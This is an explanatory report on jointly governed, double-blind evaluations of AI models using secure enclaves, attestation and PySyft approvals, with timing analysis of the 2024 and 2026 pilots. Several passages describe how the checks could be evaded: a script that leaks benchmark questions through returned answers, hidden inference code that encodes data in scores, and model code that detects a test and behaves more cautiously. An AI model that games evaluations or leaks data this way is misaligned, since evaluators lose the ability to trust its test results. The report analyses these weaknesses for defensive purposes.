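# Co-governance of AI evaluations: how several parties approve each computation, and why agreeing can take longer than running the test

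## What it means to govern an AI evaluation jointly

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Companies evaluate their own models, and outside organisations evaluate them too, including non-profits and government bodies such as the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute). When an outside organisation tests a commercial model, both sides have something to keep secret. The company protects the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and its inference code (the software that uses the weights to produce answers). The testers protect their questions, because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability being tested.

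Normally, either the evaluators hand over their prompts or the company hands over its model's weights, as Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. In practice, the evaluators usually hand over their prompts, sending them through the company's application programming interface (API), the same kind of channel that paying customers use. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google or the non-profit OpenMined, write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights in order to keep a benchmark secret. They also cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. That finding is evidence that test questions reach training data, but not that they get there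 through an owner's API.

Co-governance is an arrangement in which two or more organisations must each consent before an evaluation runs on their assets. In the form discussed here, the company's model weights and the evaluator's questions go into sealed hardware, which runs only code that every party has approved. If this works, the evaluation is double-blind, meaning the evaluator never sees the weights and the company never sees the questions. However, the parties must first agree on what will run, which can take longer than running it.

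In this report, the model owner is the organisation that holds the weights and the inference code, and the evaluator is the outside organisation that tests the model. A computation is one defined run of particular code on particular assets, with a stated output and stated recipients. An audit is broader than an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations behind them. It reserves "audit" for a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which lets others rely on those claims or know that the organisation meets a standard. An evaluation may be one step in an audit, but a company can undergo many evaluations without being audited.

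### The mutual-privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) formally define the privacy problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Each side has a private set, which is the information it wants to keep from the other side, and a required set, which is what it needs from the other side for the evaluation to go ahead. There is a privacy problem when something one side requires is in the other side's private set, and a mutual privacy problem when this happens in both directions. With P for private, R for required, M for the model owner and E for the evaluator, the problem is mutual when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty.

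Suppose an evaluator has 200 secret questions about dangerous biology. The first conflict arises because the evaluator needs a version of the model without the safety training that makes it refuse, to find out the most it can do, and the owner would rather not let that version out. The second arises because the owner needs assurance that the testers are staying within the agreed bounds. The obvious way to get it is to watch the prompts, which would reveal the questions. Bucknall and colleagues concede that this second conflict is indirect, since an owner may not need the questions themselves, so an owner that could get its assurance some other way would no longer need to see them.

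Some evaluation methods call for more than the model's answers. They require white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activity as it runs. Published accounts differ on how often outsiders get this access. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), external evaluators have not yet piloted it on closed models. Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators do receive weights for certain high-stakes tests, but that most of these evaluators are closely tied to the model's owner, for example as its employees.

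If evaluators keep their methods secret from a model's owner, they lose some of the help that the owner, who knows the model best, could give. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who felt, after an outside audit of one of the company's models, that they could have helped the auditors find more had they known the methods. Bucknall and colleagues answer that owners can instead give evaluators more information about the model, even if evaluators then waste some effort rediscovering what the owner already knew. A maker that knows exactly how a test works can design its product to pass it. They give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from inputs such as steering position and speed.

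### Enclaves, attestation and mock assets

A secure enclave is hardware that encrypts the data it processes so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip also creates a new key to encrypt everything in working memory, then destroys the key when the enclave stops. A cloud provider that opened the machine and copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

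Encryption alone doesn't let the evaluator check what the software inside the enclave is doing with the evaluator's questions. Attestation addresses this with a signed report from the hardware that identifies the software the enclave is running. The report contains hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the software. Each party works out the hashes it expects, compares them with the report, and releases its secret only if they match.

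The textbook case is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They read a short open-source program that compares two numbers, check by attestation that the enclave is running that program and nothing else, and upload their balances. The program returns the name of the richer one and deletes everything else.

This is safe because both parties read the program. Attestation establishes which code is running, not whether it is harmless, and an enclave will run a script that prints the weights just as it runs one that prints a score. Human judgement is still needed, but it comes earlier, when each party reads the proposed code and decides whether to allow its secret into the enclave.

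Evaluations are harder than the millionaires' case because the code itself may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting the owner black out part of its inference code. Software then checks that the hidden part calls only operations on an allow-list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

Researchers may also have to write code for a model or dataset they aren't allowed to see. They can use a mock asset, which is an invented stand-in with the same format as the secret one. A mock benchmark, for example, might hold three made-up questions in the same columns as the real ones. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI in which a researcher could develop the evaluation code against mocks and then submit it for approval. With mocks, the researcher can write the code without access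 to the real assets, but reviewers still have to read it.

### Structured transparency

The idea behind these tools applies beyond AI. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "structured transparency" for systems that enforce set rules about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. A secret ballot is one example, because the public learns the count without learning how any individual voted.

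Sharing information creates two problems. The copy problem is that whoever receives a copy can do as they like with it. The bundling problem is that one fact often cannot be shared without others. For example, a driving licence that proves its holder's age also shows everything else on the card. An evaluator that only wants to know how a model answers 200 questions faces both problems if the only way to find out privately is to obtain a copy of the model's weights.

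Their framework has five parts. Input privacy means that a party can process information without seeing it, which is the purpose of an enclave's encrypted memory. Input verification means checking where information came from, and output verification means checking that it was processed as intended. Attestation helps mainly with output verification. Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from the result to the secret. An enclave does not provide this, so somebody has to judge whether the agreed output reveals too much. Flow governance concerns who has the authority to change the flow of information, and they compare it to a safe-deposit box that opens only with several keys. Co-governance is flow governance applied to an evaluation. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) had already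 suggested opening especially sensitive models to research only when several parties approve.

OpenMined, a non-profit founded in 2017, builds software on this framework and is particularly interested in outside scrutiny of AI. Its open-source Python library, PySyft, lets one organisation submit code, lets the others review and approve it, and then runs the approved code on assets that the submitter cannot see. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026) describes the 2024 pilot as a test with public assets, namely an old open model and part of a public dataset. In 2026, two evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts, the first time both sides had real secrets to protect.

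An evaluation is co-governed if each party can stop a computation from running. Using PySyft does not guarantee this. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a 2023 project in which researchers sent code to the video platform Dailymotion, and Dailymotion alone decided whether to run it on its data. In the 2024 pilot, Anthropic and UK AISI could each approve or deny every computation, which Beers and Toner call "shared governance". The enclave company Tinfoil sells a similar idea as a "verifiable clean room", which McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe as a place where parties that do not trust each other run a workload both have agreed on.

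### API testing, custody and joint exercises

By that test, evaluation through the owner's API is not co-governed, however good the contract. The owner can withdraw access at any time. The evaluator can decline to send its questions, but once it sends them, it has no technical control over what happens to them. An API solves the copy and bundling problems for the owner, as Bluemke and colleagues point out, because the weights stay on the owner's systems, but it solves neither problem for the evaluator.

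Evaluators and model owners rely on contracts and promises instead. Isaac and colleagues write that strict contracts and zero-logging protocols, under which the owner keeps no record of the prompts, have "long kept external test prompts confidential". That may well be true, but Google is the party making the promise, and Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could check whether an owner keeps it. The terms also tend to favour the owner. Brundage and colleagues find that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

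Another option is to give both secrets to a neutral party. Bucknall and colleagues consider an intermediary who would see the whole evaluation and tell each side what it needs to know. This would need no new technology, but owners would have to give up some control, and everyone would have to trust the intermediary. Trask and colleagues called this the recursive oversight problem in 2020, because an overseer who can see everything is one more party who could misuse it. The parties consent once, to the intermediary, who then decides what to run. If the intermediary had to ask both parties before every run, this would be co-governance without the enclave.

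The enclave also relies on third parties, so it differs from custody less sharply than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. Users must trust the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider not to collude against them. In the 2026 pilots, Google owned the model and supplied the cloud. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so evaluators had to trust the company more. Each party still had a veto, but the evidence on which an evaluator would base a refusal came partly from Google.

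Joint testing exercises have the least to do with co-governance, although their name makes them sound the closest to it. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third round of tests by an international network of government institutes, this time on AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, France and Kenya contributed tasks, and several countries translated the data into their own languages. For the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two public benchmarks on two open-source models from a common baseline, and each then varied the settings. The institutes were sharing the work and comparing methods. UK AISI mentions no rule that let one institute stop another's run, and there was little reason to want one, because the benchmarks were public and a disagreement over settings would have made the results less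 comparable without exposing anything secret.

### Agreement time and technical latency

When each party has a veto, an evaluation involves two kinds of time. Agreement time is spent proposing, understanding, reviewing and approving a computation. Technical latency is the time it takes to move the assets into the enclave, run the code and return the results. Faster chips and better engineering reduce technical latency, but they don't help reviewers understand what the code does.

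In the 2024 pilot, agreement took up nearly all of the 28 minutes. Trask and colleagues now say that the main bottleneck in general is human coordination over legal agreements and code review, not computing overhead, but they refer back to the pilot and give no new timings. Almost any discussion will seem long compared with a tiny test on an old model, while half an hour would seem short compared with a benchmark that runs all night. The time spent on agreement also depends on how often the parties have to agree. Under per-computation approval, everyone must consent to every run, so fifty small experiments require fifty rounds of review. Under standing approval, the parties consent once to a class of computations that meet stated conditions.

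Standing approval is both quicker and riskier because nobody reviews the individual run. In a review, the model's owner checks for code that would copy the weights out, and the evaluator checks for code that would record the test questions. It remains to be determined when agreeing takes longer than running the test, and whether the parties can agree faster without losing these protections.

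## What the parties approve, step by step

How long a review takes depends on what the reviewers have to check. Besides checking the script, each party needs to know which assets it will use, what software will surround it and who will get the results. The 2024 pilot is the easiest case to follow because its assets were harmless. GPT-2, an open model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology problems, for UK AISI's confidential questions.

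### One computation in the 2024 pilot

Anthropic and UK AISI each set up their own server, which PySyft calls a Datasite, and loaded it with an asset and a mock of that asset. The enclave was a third machine, in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip (GPU). Connecting the machines meant opening firewalls, which Trask and colleagues report needed explicit approval from both parties. Either organisation could therefore have stopped the project before there was any code to discuss.

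A researcher at either organisation could then propose an evaluation by looking at the two mocks and writing Python code that worked on them. The code could do anything Python allows, including importing third-party packages. Neither organisation had much to refuse at this stage, because each had invented its own mock and could put as little in it as it liked. The exception was the model's architecture. The researcher could see all of GPT-2's architecture, and Trask and colleagues concede that a real model owner would need to keep parts of its architecture hidden.

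Next, the researcher submitted the code with a set of policies, rules that the software enforces when the code runs. Input policies determine which assets the code may use, output policies govern what comes out, and runtime policies cover the circumstances of the run. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes a standard pair, with an input policy that restricts the code to one named asset and an output policy that lets it run once. OpenMined's *Requests API (.requests)* requires any request to run code to at least name the asset.

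Anthropic and UK AISI reviewed the submission independently. Each saw the code, the policies and the settings for the run, along with a shared log of everything anyone had done in the project. Each could also check the enclave's software through an attestation service. Neither saw the other's asset. If satisfied, each signed all the code that would run, and nothing ran unless both had signed.

This review is harder than the one PySyft was first built for, in which one organisation checks requests to use its own data. In OpenMined's *Part 4*, a tutorial on that simpler case, the reviewer runs the submitted code on mock data, then on the real data, and checks the result before approving its release. Reviewers in a co-governed evaluation can't do this. Anthropic doesn't have UK AISI's questions, so it can test the code only on mock data, and the code first runs on the real assets after both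 parties have consented.

Once both had approved, the researcher started the run. The Datasites sent their assets to the enclave over encrypted channels, the enclave ran the code, and the result went to the authorised recipients, which in the pilot meant only that researcher. The enclave then shut down and erased whatever was left. Trask and colleagues describe no further checkpoint at which either organisation would inspect the result before its release and could catch something a reviewer had missed.

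### What the 2026 procedure changed

For the double-blind pilots, Trask and colleagues set out seven steps:

1. The model owner and the evaluator gather their assets and code and confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed report on its software.
4. Each may upload a mock for the other to write code against. They can skip this if the model accepts requests in a standard format.
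5. Each uploads its real asset and its code, with passages blacked out if necessary.
6. Each receives the other's code, together with proof that the blacked-out passages call only permitted operations, and approves it or doesn't.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to the recipients chosen at submission.

In 2024, one researcher wrote a single script and both organisations read it. Under the newer procedure, the owner submits inference code, the evaluator submits evaluation code, and each reviews the other's code. Each can also hide part of its code, which nobody could do in 2024.

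The 2026 procedure also changed the order of events. In 2024, each organisation kept its assets in-house until both had approved the code. In 2026, the parties upload their assets to the enclave at step 5, before the review at step 6. A party that refuses at step 6 has therefore already uploaded its secret assets, and it relies on PySyft to block unapproved computations until the enclave shuts down.

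Trask and colleagues write that the party hosting the enclave gains only one privilege, the ability to switch it off. But Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview*, which describes the enclave service used in 2026, assumes the host can also shrink the machine's memory, change its disks or alter its firewall rules. Any of these might push the software into poorly tested error-handling code. This doesn't let the host read anything directly, but it gives an evaluator some reason to care who the host is.

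### The object of approval

The parties approve a computation with five specific parts: the code, the assets it runs on, the software stack it runs in, the output it produces, and the recipients of that output. Changing any part makes it a different computation, so under per-computation approval the parties have to consent again.

| Part | How the parties fix it | What could happen if they left it open |
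|---|---|---|
| Code | Each party reads the script and approves that version | Someone adds a line that copies the questions |
| Assets | An input policy names the model and the question set | The approved script runs on a more sensitive dataset |
| Software stack | Each party compares the attestation report with the hashes it expects | An altered copy of PySyft runs code that nobody approved |
| Output | An output policy limits what is released and how often | The model's full answers leave along with the score |
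| Recipients | The parties name them when they submit the code | The right result reaches the wrong organisation |

The parties can inspect the code but not each other's assets, so approving "these assets" means approving a label. The input policy guarantees that the code runs on whatever the owner uploaded under that label, but not that the owner uploaded the model it sells to customers rather than a better-behaved version. Google Cloud warns that encrypted data "isn't necessarily trusted data" and that a participant can feed in distorted data to learn about someone else's. It expects the code's developers to defend against this with differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise to results so that nobody can infer a single record from them. Noise could help to protect individual questions, but an evaluator who doubts that it has tested the right model needs other evidence.

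### How attestation ties the approval to the run

Suppose an enclave's operating system still allows remote login. The evaluator checks the signed report, finds the expected software and uploads its questions. An administrator then logs in and changes the code. The report was accurate when the chip signed it, but it no longer describes the code that is running. Trask and colleagues use a case like this to show that an enclave must run modified software, with no support for remote login, a keyboard or a screen, and with outgoing messages removed or tightly limited.

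The parties therefore have to check every layer of software in the enclave, from the firmware through the operating system to PySyft, because a flaw in any layer can undo the protection of the rest. Engineers call these layers the trusted computing base.

The first mechanism is measurement. As the machine starts, each layer computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, so the hashes form a chain from the firmware up to the application. The hardware signs the chain with a key that nobody can extract. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which applies the same technique to AI safety benchmarks, notes that including the enclave's base image in the chain also lets users stop accepting an image's hash when researchers find a vulnerability in it.

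The enclave also creates a new key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the report. A party that encrypts its secret with that key knows that only the measured machine can read it. Without this step, an attacker's machine could pass along another machine's genuine report and collect the secret itself.

A hash identifies the program the enclave is running but doesn't show what that program does. Reproducible builds link the hash to the source code. If the source code is public and compiling it always gives exactly the same file, anyone can compile it, compute the hash and compare it with the enclave's. A party without the skill or time can ask someone it trusts to do this. All honest rebuilders will get the same hash, so a mismatch published by one of them is enough to expose a substitution.

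Finally, each party verifies the report for itself. It compares the hashes and checks that the report contains a random number it sent to the enclave, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report. In this design, no party has to rely on another party or a central service to vouch for the result.

The parties must still place some trust in the manufacturer, because the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed source and nobody outside AMD or Intel can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues answer that these layers are identical for every customer, so an operator cannot use them against a chosen victim, and that users can reject versions they consider too old. This answers the worry about a targeted back door well, but it is less reassuring about an accidental flaw in the microcode, which would expose every customer at once.

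The attestation report also can't cover the evaluation script, because in the 2026 procedure the parties request the report at step 3 and upload their code at step 5. The report identifies the copy of PySyft, which then has to make sure that only approved scripts run. Even if the report is valid, an unapproved script could run if PySyft fails to enforce the approvals.

According to GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 did not check submitted code for dangerous operations such as opening files, and ran approved code without isolating it from the server. The advisory rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Human review was the only barrier in those versions, so a malicious script that got past the reviewers could have taken over the whole server, including the part that enforces approvals. The 2026 pilots used version 0.10, which is outside the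 range that GitLab lists as affected.

### Two scripts, one of which leaks

Take the evaluator with 200 secret questions about dangerous biology. It writes a script that asks the model each question, marks the answer right or wrong, and returns the total to both parties:

```python
def evaluate(model, questions):
    points = 0
    for q in questions:
        answer = model.answer(q.text)
        points += grade(answer, q.marking_guide)
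    return {"score": points}
```

The owner learns a number between 0 and 200. Now suppose that the owner's engineers ask for a small change. They want to be able to tell whether a low score comes from ignorance or from a formatting bug, so the script should keep the answers too:

```python
def evaluate(model, questions):
    points, answers = 0, []
    for q in questions:
        answer = model.answer(q.text)
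        answers.append(answer)
        points += grade(answer, q.marking_guide)
    return {"score": points, "answers": answers}
```

The request is reasonable, but granting it would ruin the benchmark. A model asked how to grow a certain bacterium will write a paragraph about growing that bacterium, and the owner could reconstruct most of the questions from 200 such paragraphs. The same change would reveal much less if the questions were multiple choice and each answer was a single letter, so the reviewer has to understand the test as well as the code.

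Nothing in the hardware distinguishes the two scripts. They use the same software stack, so the attestation report is the same, and both run correctly on mocks. The enclave would encrypt the answers in memory, keep them from the cloud provider, and deliver them to the owner as the parties had agreed. The owner's reviewer has no reason to object, since the owner's secrets are safe either way, so somebody on the evaluator's side has to notice the extra item in the last line and refuse.

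OpenMined's guide includes a sample output policy that releases only the fields named in advance. If the parties had named only "score", the answers would never have left the enclave. But the policy checks only the fields' names, so a script that packed all 200 answers into the "score" field would satisfy it. This example suggests why OpenMined presents its policies as something to use together with manual code review.

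### Approving code that a party cannot read

Both scripts are short, and both parties can read every line. A commercial model's inference code is much longer, and the owner may redact parts of it, such as the code that makes the model fast. The evaluator may also want to hide its grading method. Each party may then have to approve code that it can't fully read.

Trask and colleagues argue that a party can do so safely. Their argument has five premises:

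1. Secret code is made of smaller functions, which are made of smaller functions again. Far enough down, the operations are too basic to contain a trade secret. Adding two arrays of numbers is one of them.
2. The basic operations come from open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, so both parties can read them.
3. These libraries clearly separate the operations that use the network from those that only calculate, so it is possible to draw up an allow-list of operations that only calculate.
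4. Software can check that the blacked-out passages call nothing outside the allow-list. OpenMined's tool for this is called syft-restrict, and the enclave vouches for its result.
5. If no operation in a hidden passage sends data out of the enclave, or writes data to a place from which it would be sent out, then the passage as a whole doesn't send data out.

The evaluator can therefore read the visible code, rely on the check for the rest, and approve. The same reasoning is meant to apply when the evaluator hides code from the owner.

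The fifth premise is where I would expect most of the trouble, if "send" covers more than an explicit network call.

The hidden passage must return its results to the visible code, and some of those results leave the enclave. Suppose the owner receives only the score. Hidden inference code can read the questions, so a dishonest owner could write code that deliberately gets some answers wrong to encode a message in the score. A score between 0 and 200 has 201 possible values, so it carries less than 8 bits, about one letter of text. Fifty runs would carry fewer than fifty letters. The benchmark would leak slowly because the output is small and the number of runs is limited. The parties have to set both limits themselves; the allow-list does not limit the leak.

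The evaluator's hidden code needs stricter limits, because the evaluator usually receives the output. Code that only calculates could still copy some of the model's weights into what looks like a list of results. Trask and colleagues require the evaluator's allow-list to exclude operations that leak intellectual property, as well as those that use the network, but they don't explain how to identify the operations that leak it. The simplest safeguard would be to let the evaluator's code only question the model and receive its answers, without access to its weights, but this would rule out the white-box tests that some evaluators want.

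An allow-list also doesn't show that the hidden code represents the model faithfully. Hidden inference code could recognise a test and give more cautious answers using only ordinary calculations, such as comparing two pieces of text and choosing between two answers. It could do this without sending any data out of the enclave. Volkswagen's software similarly recognised emissions tests and lowered the cars' emissions during them.

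### The 2026 pilots

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, was the first of the two evaluators to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, part of AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers had written them under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even with the working groups that defined the benchmark's hazards.

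The enclave was a virtual machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100. Google streamed the model's weights into it, and the model ran on Google's serving software. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's responses, which its staff judged. OpenMined says that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses, and that the evaluators could not see the weights.

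AVERI thus received the raw responses, although Trask and colleagues' introductory diagram of the method shows only aggregate scores going to the evaluator. This script differs from the leaking one only in sending the responses to AVERI instead of the owner. The responses would have exposed the questions to the owner, but they revealed nothing new about them to AVERI. Sending AVERI the responses also let people judge them, which matters for a benchmark where deciding whether an answer is harmful can take some thought.

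The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a separate pilot with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues say much less about this pilot. They don't report scores or the number of prompts for either pilot, so the pilots are evidence that the procedure can work with real secrets, but little evidence of how it copes with a large evaluation. Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU, but larger models need many, and the 2024 report had already warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about a model.

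### Where the pilots fell short of the design

The design calls for builds that anyone can reproduce. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the process that produces those hashes from the code. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody without the keys can produce an identical file. AVERI could therefore confirm that the enclave was running the system Google had published, but could not rebuild that system to confirm that it came from the published source.

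The design also has each party verify the attestation report without relying on a central service. In the pilots, however, Google's service checked the hardware's evidence and issued a signed token with the result. According to Google Cloud, a recipient can validate such a token offline using a root certificate. This proves the token is genuine, but the recipient still relies on Google's judgement of the evidence. In the 2024 test, which used public assets, the equivalent services belonged to Microsoft and NVIDIA. Neither was a party to the evaluation, so in this respect the test was more independent than the pilots, which used real secrets.

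NCC Group (2025), an outside security consultancy, assessed Google's Confidential Space using source code and documentation that Google supplied, but did not examine Intel's enclave technology. Such an assessment can find weaknesses in the design, but it can't show an evaluator what a particular machine is running a year later. Google Cloud says that customers in highly regulated industries may require attestation from a third party, and an evaluator testing Google's own model has at least as much reason to want it.

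The largest gap is in the hidden code. The allow-list argument depends on that code breaking down into open-source operations, but Gemini's relied on proprietary components, which the team judged would take too much engineering to replace for this project. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and the allow-list could not cover the uninspected parts. The model server exchanged data with the other software through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. This keeps ordinary traffic off the network, but it doesn't by itself prevent a program from opening another connection.

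Trask and colleagues report that AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the overall setup. Four of the paper's authors work at AVERI, so this is AVERI's account as well as Google's. AVERI could have refused, and its consent was informed, as co-governance requires. But it relied on Google's good faith for part of the code, as evaluators who send prompts through an API already do, although the enclave limited how much it had to take on trust. The paper doesn't say whether Singapore AISI was told about the same problem or accepted it on the same terms.

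## How long agreement took, and when it dominates

Trask and colleagues don't report how long AVERI took to decide whether to accept code it couldn't inspect. For the 2024 pilot, they published how long the whole process took and how much of that time the machines took.

### Twenty-eight minutes on a call

Trask and colleagues set up the 2024 pilot to study how two organisations jointly approve a computation. They planned to assess how much the parties trusted the arrangement, how many people and how much time coordination took, and how long each party needed to get the approvals required to take part.

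The run tested GPT-2 on five biology questions, and everyone with a say in it was on one call. They wrote the evaluation, approved it and ran it in 28 minutes 3 seconds. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the code and delivering the result took 1 minute 11 seconds. The other 26 minutes 52 seconds were agreement time.

Agreement therefore took about 96% of the total time and the machines about 4%. Eliminating the machine time would have made the process only 1.04 times faster (28:03 divided by 26:52). Halving the agreement time would have made it 1.9 times faster, reducing the total to 14 minutes 37 seconds.

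Trask and colleagues drew the same lesson. They attributed the 71 seconds to immature code that more engineering would fix, and wrote that this part of the result was "not especially interesting" except perhaps to certain donors and engineers. They wanted future research to shorten the half hour of discussion instead.

### What the timing includes and leaves out

The 96% comes from a single run, and it could be much too high or much too low for other evaluations.

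This figure may be too high, partly because the 26:52 includes writing the code. An evaluator has to write code even when it tests a model through an ordinary API, so needing the other party's consent doesn't add that time. Trask and colleagues don't separate writing from reviewing. If writing took ten minutes, for example, explaining and approving took 16:52, or 60% of the total. The participants were also trying out a new procedure, so a second run of a similar script would presumably go faster.

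The size of the test matters even more, because five questions to GPT-2 give an H100 almost nothing to do.

There are also reasons to think 26:52 is too short. Everyone was on the call, so nobody had to wait for a reply. Both assets were public, so a reviewer who missed a leak would have lost nothing. Someone protecting real weights would probably read the code more slowly, try it on mock assets and ask a colleague to review it.

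The 28 minutes also leave out the work that made the call possible, such as setting up the servers and opening the firewalls. Contracts and scoping can take far longer than any of this. Trask and colleagues named the time each party spent collecting approvals for the pilot as one of their measures, but they give no value for it. That figure would have captured some of this work and might well have been the largest in the report.

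Beers and Toner give a different time for what appears to be the same run. They write that once the model and the dataset were in the enclave, running the evaluation "took under two hours", which few people would say of a 71-second run. They cite Trask and colleagues' account as their source on the pilot, but that account gives only 71 seconds. Beers and Toner may have included the discussion, had another session in mind, or repeated a cautious upper limit that someone gave them. Including the discussion fits badly with Trask and colleagues' account, in which the parties approved the code before the assets moved to the enclave.

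The difference matters a good deal for the headline figure, because agreement would have taken 18% of the total if the machines had needed two hours and the people still 26 minutes 52 seconds. The 71-second figure is the better one to use because it is more precise and comes from the people who ran the test, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

### Longer runs and more of them

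If A is the agreement time and T is the technical latency, agreement's share of the total time is A/(A + T), which is more than half whenever A is larger than T. If A stays at 26 minutes 52 seconds, the share falls to about 31% for a one-hour run and 4% for a ten-hour run.

T also grows with the size of the model. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sending them to the enclave at one gigabyte per second would take about 17 minutes, before the model could answer any questions.

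But A probably wouldn't stay at 26:52 for a large evaluation, because the code would be longer and the parties would have more to settle. Trask and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had yet worked out how clusters of enclaves would schedule large workloads, how the parties would follow a run's progress, or how they would negotiate the cost of the computing. So a tenfold increase in T would bring some increase in A, though nobody has measured how much.

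The bigger problem with the formula is that it describes one computation, and researchers seldom run just one. The first run might reveal a formatting bug. The second might show that the model refuses half the questions, so the evaluator wants to reword them and then try a different temperature setting. Under per-computation approval, each new run needs new consent. For n computations with a combined technical latency of T, agreement's share of the total time becomes nA/(nA + T).

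If the parties take 26 minutes 52 seconds to agree on each computation, twenty computations take 8 hours 57 minutes of agreement, with everyone present throughout. If six people have to be on the call, that is about 54 person-hours. If the runs are as short as the pilot's, all twenty take less than 24 minutes of machine time. The table compares approving a given amount of machine time once with approving it in twenty parts.

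| Combined technical latency | Agreement's share with one approval | Agreement's share with twenty approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 31% | 90% |
| 2 hours | 18% | 82% |
| 10 hours | 4% | 47% |
| 24 hours | 2% | 27% |

The right-hand column probably overstates the time approvals would take in practice, since reviewing a script that differs from the last one by a single line shouldn't take 27 minutes. If the first review took 26:52 and the other nineteen took five minutes each, reviews would take about two hours, or 17% of the total time for an evaluation with ten hours of technical latency. Approving the runs in a batch would save more. Still, agreement can take up a large share of the time even in a long evaluation if it requires many separate approvals. Exploratory studies require the most because each result suggests the next test.

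### What the enclave adds to the machine time

Running the evaluation in an enclave increases T. Trask and colleagues put this overhead below 5% in both of their reports. The figure in the 2026 paper comes from a 2023 post by NVIDIA, which makes the chips. If that figure held for the 2024 pilot, the enclave added at most about three seconds to the 28 minutes.

More recent measurements range from under 1% to around 40%. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran language models on H100s and found that the enclave reduced throughput, the amount of text generated per second, by 4–8%. The penalty shrank as inputs grew longer and as the GPU processed more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. An enclave slows the movement of data in and out of the GPU but hardly slows calculation on it, so the penalty is smaller when the GPU does more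 calculation per transfer. A five-question test is therefore close to the worst case. The penalty should be smaller for a benchmark of several thousand questions, as long as the evaluator sends them in large batches.

The closest match to the 2026 pilots is *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), which used the same type of Google machine and found a larger slowdown. Wang, Waqas and Smith sent requests at a fixed rate to two open models, with and without the enclave's protection. By their figures, generating the same amount of text would take 17.7% longer in the enclave with Mistral-7B and 21.1% longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the larger model.

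Wang and colleagues describe these percentages as drops in throughput, but they slightly overstate the drops by dividing the difference by the enclave's speed instead of the ordinary speed. Dividing by the ordinary speed, as is usual, gives drops of 15.0% and 17.5%. Wang and colleagues' percentages are more useful for planning an evaluation, though, because they give the extra time directly.

In a second experiment, they kept a fixed number of requests in progress and started a new one whenever another finished. This is closer to how an evaluator would run a benchmark. The gap ranged from 11.5% to 20.2%, and the larger model reached its maximum speed under a lighter load than it did outside the enclave. They suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point for similar machines. They tested only two models on one configuration and didn't trace the slowdown to particular components,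 so it's hard to know how much of it better software would remove.

Most of the slowdown from the protection may come from how the software is configured. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a newer chip, the B200. They ran each workload twice on the same machine, changing only whether the protection was on. The models lost about 1–3% of their throughput with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software.

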